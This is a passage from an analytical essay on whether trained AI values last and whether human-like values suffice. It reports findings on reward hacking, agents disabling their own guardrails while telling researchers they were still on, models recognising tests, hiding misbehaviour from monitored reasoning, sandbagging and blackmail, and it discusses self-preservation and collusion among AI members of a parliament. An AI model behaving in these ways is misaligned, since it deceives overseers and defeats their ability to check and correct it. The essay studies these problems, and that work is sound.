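OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives more favourable results from an outside comparison by the security company Gray Swan. Across 25 test scenarios, Gray Swan found reward hacking in 0.8 per cent of GPT-6.2 Astra's cases, compared with 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5,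 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of the strongest models had the lowest rates, so reward hacking is evidently not an unavoidable result of making models more capable.

Other disclosures make it harder to treat these results as settled. In September 2026, OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour, including invented data and attempts to evade oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Cases*. The following month, Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* that agents had switched off their safeguards and told researchers the safeguards were still on.

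### Tests that models recognise

A weakness of all these tests is that a model may behave well because it has noticed it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues cite direct evidence of this from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never chose blackmail in the original scenario but did so in about 7 per cent of runs when researchers suppressed the internal activity that represented being tested.

Suppose a model never breaks a rule when it suspects a test, but otherwise breaks it 7 per cent of the time. If it recognises nine out of ten tests, its developers will measure a violation rate of 0.7 per cent, a tenth of the rate they should expect in use. A new model with the same values that recognised 99 out of 100 tests would appear ten times better behaved.

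Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the research in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Perhaps it took the situation less seriously because it thought the scenario was fictional. There are too few runs to tell, and a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

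In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports on the model's testing, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's recognition of tests limits what the alignment results can establish. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was also better at keeping misbehaviour out of the written reasoning that developers monitor. OpenAI has also conceded, Transformer reports, that it probably could not detect GPT-6 Astra secretly underperforming on purpose.

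Some people inside AI companies doubt that their checks will keep up. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026) relays a report by the news site Axios, to which at least 24 people said that researchers could not control the most advanced models. The opinions are anonymous, and the article offers no measurements to support them. Anthropic makes a related point about its own evidence. It could take some comfort from the good record of earlier models because they lacked the skill to hide bad goals reliably through months of heavy use, but a good record is weaker evidence for more skilled models.

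### What would show that a value had lasted

The most direct evidence would come from comparing two copies of the household assistant before and after further training. Its makers could teach only one copy to respect the family's privacy, then give both the same errand training and test them at intervals. If the copy that had learned about privacy still opened fewer letters after long errand training, the difference would measure how much of the lesson had lasted. Without the other copy, the makers could not tell whether the lesson had survived or whether errand training had simply never encouraged opening letters.

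The tests would also have to cover situations the assistant had not practised. Brennan and colleagues propose raising the value of the task above anything in training while keeping the rule fixed, to see whether violations increase with the stakes. They would also vary the amount and order of human feedback and sandbox training in an open language model. For the assistant, a tester could replace the letter with a diary and make the errand urgent. The tester should also have the family openly change a rule, such as by letting the assistant open letters from the school. An assistant that still left those letters unopened, or hid that it was doing so, would have a lasting habit but a poor understanding of what the family valued.

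Rare violations take many trials to find. If an assistant breaks a rule once in 1,000 cases, a tester who runs 20 trials will almost certainly see no violations. The tester would need about 3,000 trials without a violation to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. Even that would not establish a rate of zero, and it would be weak evidence if the assistant recognised that it was being tested. Testers can suppress the internal signs of recognition, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or examine records of ordinary use instead of running trials.

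Real failures may be the most informative cases, because nobody staged them. According to The Decoder, METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, wants companies to log these failures and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. The investigators would ask which motives drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. For the Hugging Face agents, that would mean examining the rewards they received in training, which the outside researchers' brief did not cover.

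## Whether human-like values would be good enough

Suppose training works, and the household assistant leaves the letters shut because it cares about the family's privacy, even in a new house and under pressure. Whether this would solve alignment depends partly on what "human-like values" means. People want things for themselves, such as money, status and a long life. They also keep rules that let them live together, and they have tastes and customs that differ between cultures. An assistant that copied people's self-interest might want savings of its own and resist replacement. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum post, warns that a pretrained language model plays human characters, including their survival instinct, and argues that developers must keep self-preservation out of an aligned system's final goals. People who hope that machines will acquire human values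 mostly mean the shared rules and the concern for others.

### Copied values and anchored ones

A culture passes on vices as well as rules, and Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) argue in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* that a machine cannot learn to distinguish them by copying people. They call alignment mimetic when a machine imitates what people do, prefer or say about values, and anchored when its conduct rests on principles about what is good in itself, such as honesty or fairness. A mimetic machine might be as honest as the average person, whereas an anchored one would always be honest, except in well-known cases such as when an armed madman asks where your spouse is.

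No valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Even if few people tell the truth, it does not follow that lying is acceptable. Likewise, the fact that people value something cannot by itself show that a machine ought to act on it.

A defender of copying human values can make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because most people cheat a little, and machines that did the same would cause harm. The premise also defeats itself, because people do not want to have all the values they observe in one another. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, soon repeated their racist and misogynistic messages. Voting does not guarantee good values either, since Pennsylvania's legislators voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the vote.

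One of the principles they would use as an anchor is a test of whether a person's reasons could apply to everyone. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because they want it (C₁) and can get away with taking it (C₂). Call the theft A. The plan of a person *a* is acceptable only if *a* can rationally believe that the following is possible:

C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ [everyone with reasons C₁ and C₂ also does A].

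If everyone with these reasons stole, the shop would install security and the thief could no longer get away with it, so the plan fails.

Observation still has a role in this scheme. In some countries, drivers join a busy road without waiting for a gap, and traffic keeps moving because everyone expects it. A machine would have to watch local drivers to find out whether this plan passes the test there, but it would not get the principle itself from them.

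Kim and colleagues identify a real gap in the case for copying human values, but anchoring an AI's values to moral principles also has problems. Somebody must choose and defend the principles, and the usual evidence for a moral principle is that it fits what thoughtful people already judge to be right. Developers would still have to get the machine to hold the principles they had written down.

The best defence of copying human values is that they include a wish to improve. Human writing contains arguments against slavery as well as defences of it, and a person who pads an expense claim may still hope that their children will be honest. A system that learned all of these values would also learn standards for criticising some of them. The wish to improve is itself a fact about what people value, so it does not prove that what people value is good, but it does weaken the practical worry that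 a system trained to copy people must copy their vices uncritically. Much depends on whether training preserves the criticism. Liu and colleagues' models amplified whichever opinion was more common in their data, and reformers usually start out as a minority, so training could weaken their influence.

### Whose culture a model copies

Human writing also represents some cultures far better than others. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) put questions from the World Values Survey to one of OpenAI's GPT models, sampling 1,000 answers to each, and compared the results with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those in countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. Across the 49 nations with the necessary data, the model's resemblance to the population fell as cultural distance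 from the United States grew. The correlation was −0.70, so distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance. On some dimensions the model was unlike any nation in the survey.

Newer models still lean toward self-expression values. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave ten survey questions to 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several from China. They placed the answers on a map whose horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and participation. Two models declined too many questions to be placed. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half, as the earlier GPT models had.

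Their exact positions mean much less. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture,

where the terms on top measure how much a model's answers vary between repeated runs and between rewordings of the prompt, and σ_culture measures how much the models differ from one another. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. A friendly or combative tone in the prompt was enough to move one model 2.4 units across the map, a distance comparable to the gaps between countries.

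The finding of a shared lean still holds, because the ratio counts only differences between models as signal. If every model were 3 points from the world average, differed from the others by 0.2 and had noise of 0.3, the ratio would be 1.5 even though the lean was ten times the noise. The measurements are too noisy to match a model to a particular country's values, but good enough to show which half of the map the models share. Models also show less variety than people do. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models' answers as a "typical person" fell in the Catholic European part of the map and were much more alike than real respondents' answers.

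The lean may affect advice too. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, for users from ten countries. On a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), the advice averaged 0.76 points above the values that people in the same country had reported in surveys. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria. For Japan it was −0.43, meaning that the advice was more collectivist than the survey responses, perhaps because the models relied on an outdated picture of the country. When users asked about challenging a manager, all three models were also more deferential than the survey results predicted.

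These figures are rough. Jeripity Venkata worked alone and used two language models as judges, whose scores correlated at only 0.575. A score of 3 for a piece of advice may not mean the same as a national average of 3 on a survey question. And someone who asks for help with an arranged marriage may be asking because they disagree with the majority around them.

Making models less Western could bring back the problem of copied vices. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compared five older models. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The less Western models were 2 to 4 per cent more likely to give answers that violated human rights, such as agreeing that a husband should always know where his wife is. The study used charters from Asia, the Arab world and Africa as well as the United Nations declaration, so its standard was not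 purely Western. But the five models differ in many ways besides culture, and three of them (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) also judged which answers were violations.

Sutrop (2020), in *Challenges of Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, thinks people will never agree on everything they want but may agree on what they do not want, and that alignment should begin there. Families in Lagos and Berlin may disagree about whether a son should let his parents choose his career, but neither wants an assistant that steals from him. This approach gives developers a workable minimum, but it helps less with wrongs that a society has not yet recognised, as the vote in Pennsylvania illustrates.

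### Decent values and great power

Few people behave well when nobody can stop them. One of van Merwijk's readers objected that ordinary upbringing doesn't produce anyone fit to hold the powers of an advanced AI. This problem would remain even if the AI's values were as good as a decent person's.

A simple model shows why. Suppose an agent keeps an agreement when

c + p × L ≥ g,

where *g* is what it would gain by breaking the agreement, *c* is how much it would mind doing so, *p* is the chance that others catch and punish it, and *L* is what the punishment would cost. Among equals, *p* might be 0.5, *L* 20 and *g* 10. The expected punishment is then 10, and even an agent with no conscience at all keeps the agreement. If the agent becomes so powerful that *p* falls to 0.01, the expected punishment is 0.2 and only a conscience worth at least 9.8 will hold it back. A fairly decent agent with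 a *c* of 5 was sincere all along, and it now breaks the agreement. Nothing in its earlier conduct could have revealed this.

One reply is that an AI needs only the values of a decent person, not an ideal one. People trust imperfect people with their house keys and savings, and this usually works. Barnett set a similar human-level standard for a machine's judgement. This standard seems reasonable for an assistant that runs one household, but less so for a single model that runs millions, because a weakness that would do local harm in one person would recur in every home. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) likewise accept that a personal assistant with little effect on others might follow its owner's preferences, but they do not accept that a system able to shape humanity's future should depend on one person's whims.

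Another reply is that institutions can restrain AI systems as they restrain people. Courts, audits and elections exist because people don't expect officials to be perfectly virtuous. Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. As a test, they suggest fine-tuning three copies of GPT-4 to reason as a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common sense. Researchers would then offer the parliament a slightly larger budget in return for the death of a fictional person whom the members believe to be real. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted against the offer.

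If each of three members approves a harmful plan one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve it one time in 1,000. But if all three fall for the same persuasive argument in 5 per cent of cases, requiring unanimity cannot bring the rate below 5 per cent. Copies of one model, or models with the same cultural leanings, are likely to share mistakes. Dale and Saad acknowledge that members might collude, and that the scheme suits only decisions where waiting is safe, which excludes driving on a motorway. Human institutions also work partly because no official can overpower everyone else, so they are a stronger answer while AI systems remain weak enough for people or other AI systems to stop.

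### Who counts as a person

An AI could keep every rule it learned from people and still be dangerous if it applied the rules only to other AI systems. It could, for example, honour its agreements with other machines while managing humans as livestock. People limit their own rules in similar ways. They condemn killing but do not usually extend the rule to the animals they eat, and the perpetrators of many atrocities began by denying that their victims were fully human.

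Training might not determine whether a system learns that rules protect humans or that they protect whoever is about as intelligent as itself. In almost all human writing, the beings who count as persons are human and are also the most intelligent beings around, so both lessons fit. They would lead to different behavior only once machines became much more intelligent than people. Langosco and colleagues showed a similar ambiguity in a game where going right always led to the coin until they moved it.

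One reply is that AI systems will take their concept of a person from human language and law, which treat humans as the standard case, an advantage animals never had. Many people also come to care about animals, while almost nobody comes to care about paperclips, so concern for weaker beings seems a natural extension of human values. But people often set that concern aside when acting on it would mean giving up a lot, and a powerful machine may have to give up a lot to accommodate humans.

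*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes to avoid the conflict by building AI that wants no moral standing and would refuse rights if people offered them. Such a machine would have no rival group of persons to favour. It would be much less like a human, since people generally want moral standing. If AI systems did have interests, excluding them from moral concern might repeat the error that people fear machines will make. Dale and Saad consider whether a bias against digital minds comes from the conditions in which humans evolved and reflects no moral truth.

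### What people would want if they knew more

One proposal for going beyond present values is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, published in 2004. An AI would predict what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had developed further together. It would then adopt the wishes on which people converged as its goal. The 1838 vote would carry little weight if its supporters would have changed their minds after learning more.

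The objection is that nobody has defined the process well enough to know whether it has a result. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* points out that the extrapolation might never settle, or might settle in more than one place. (The post also quotes a statement that Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he had published it.)

Suppose a person weighs tradition against personal freedom, and each round of reflection squares the odds in favour of whichever they already prefer, because they find arguments for that side more convincing. Someone who starts at 55 per cent for tradition has odds of 11 to 9, or 1.22. After four rounds, the odds are about 25 to 1, or 96 per cent. Someone who starts at 45 per cent ends at 4 per cent. Where each person ends up depends on where they began, and a small disagreement has become a large one. Under a slightly different rule,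 in which people overcorrect and swap the two percentages every round, their views would never settle.

Even shared moral intuitions may not be enough to define an AI's utility function. The same post describes them as an approximate partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked. People overwhelmingly agree that a world in which AI kills everyone is worse than one in which it does not, but they have no settled ranking of many pairs of good futures. A utility function must rank every pair, so many different functions would fit everything people agree on. An AI that acted only on the rankings people share would have a safer goal, but that goal would leave many decisions open.

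### What the origin of human values proves

The post's own alternative is to define human values through evolutionary psychology, which tries to explain why people have the moral intuitions they do. Dale and Saad examine arguments that treat the same origin as a reason for doubt. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply this reasoning to values:

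1. Natural selection strongly shaped some or all human values.
2. Natural selection favours what helps creatures reproduce, whether or not it is morally true.
3. People therefore lack justification for the values that it shaped.

If the argument succeeds against all values, it does not help anyone choose a better target. A developer who instead told an AI to follow the true moral theory would be relying on another value judgement, which the argument would also debunk. Narrower versions, which leave some values intact, are more useful. Some philosophers use them against selfishness or the belief that animals matter less than humans, which are among the values people would least want a powerful machine to copy.

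The origin of people's values is also less worrying if moral facts depend on people's attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. Dale and Saad answer that the origin could still matter, because people might give up a value once they learned where it came from.

Dale and Saad stress that debunking arguments are very controversial. But an AI could change its values in response to a bad argument as well as a good one. If developers kept such arguments out of training, the AI might first meet them after deployment. If developers taught it to reject favouritism towards humans, it might go on to reject a person's special concern for friends and family. Dale and Saad would rather an AI changed its values too little than too much, provided people can correct it, because a mistaken change could make a safe system catastrophic.

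Correction is difficult to guarantee because an agent with almost any values has some reason to protect them. Lynch and colleagues' judges seemed to do this when they mislabelled transcripts. Dale and Saad suggest training AI systems to seek a human overseer's approval before any high-stakes action. A household assistant that became convinced privacy was only a relic of primate rivalry would then have to ask the family before opening their letters.
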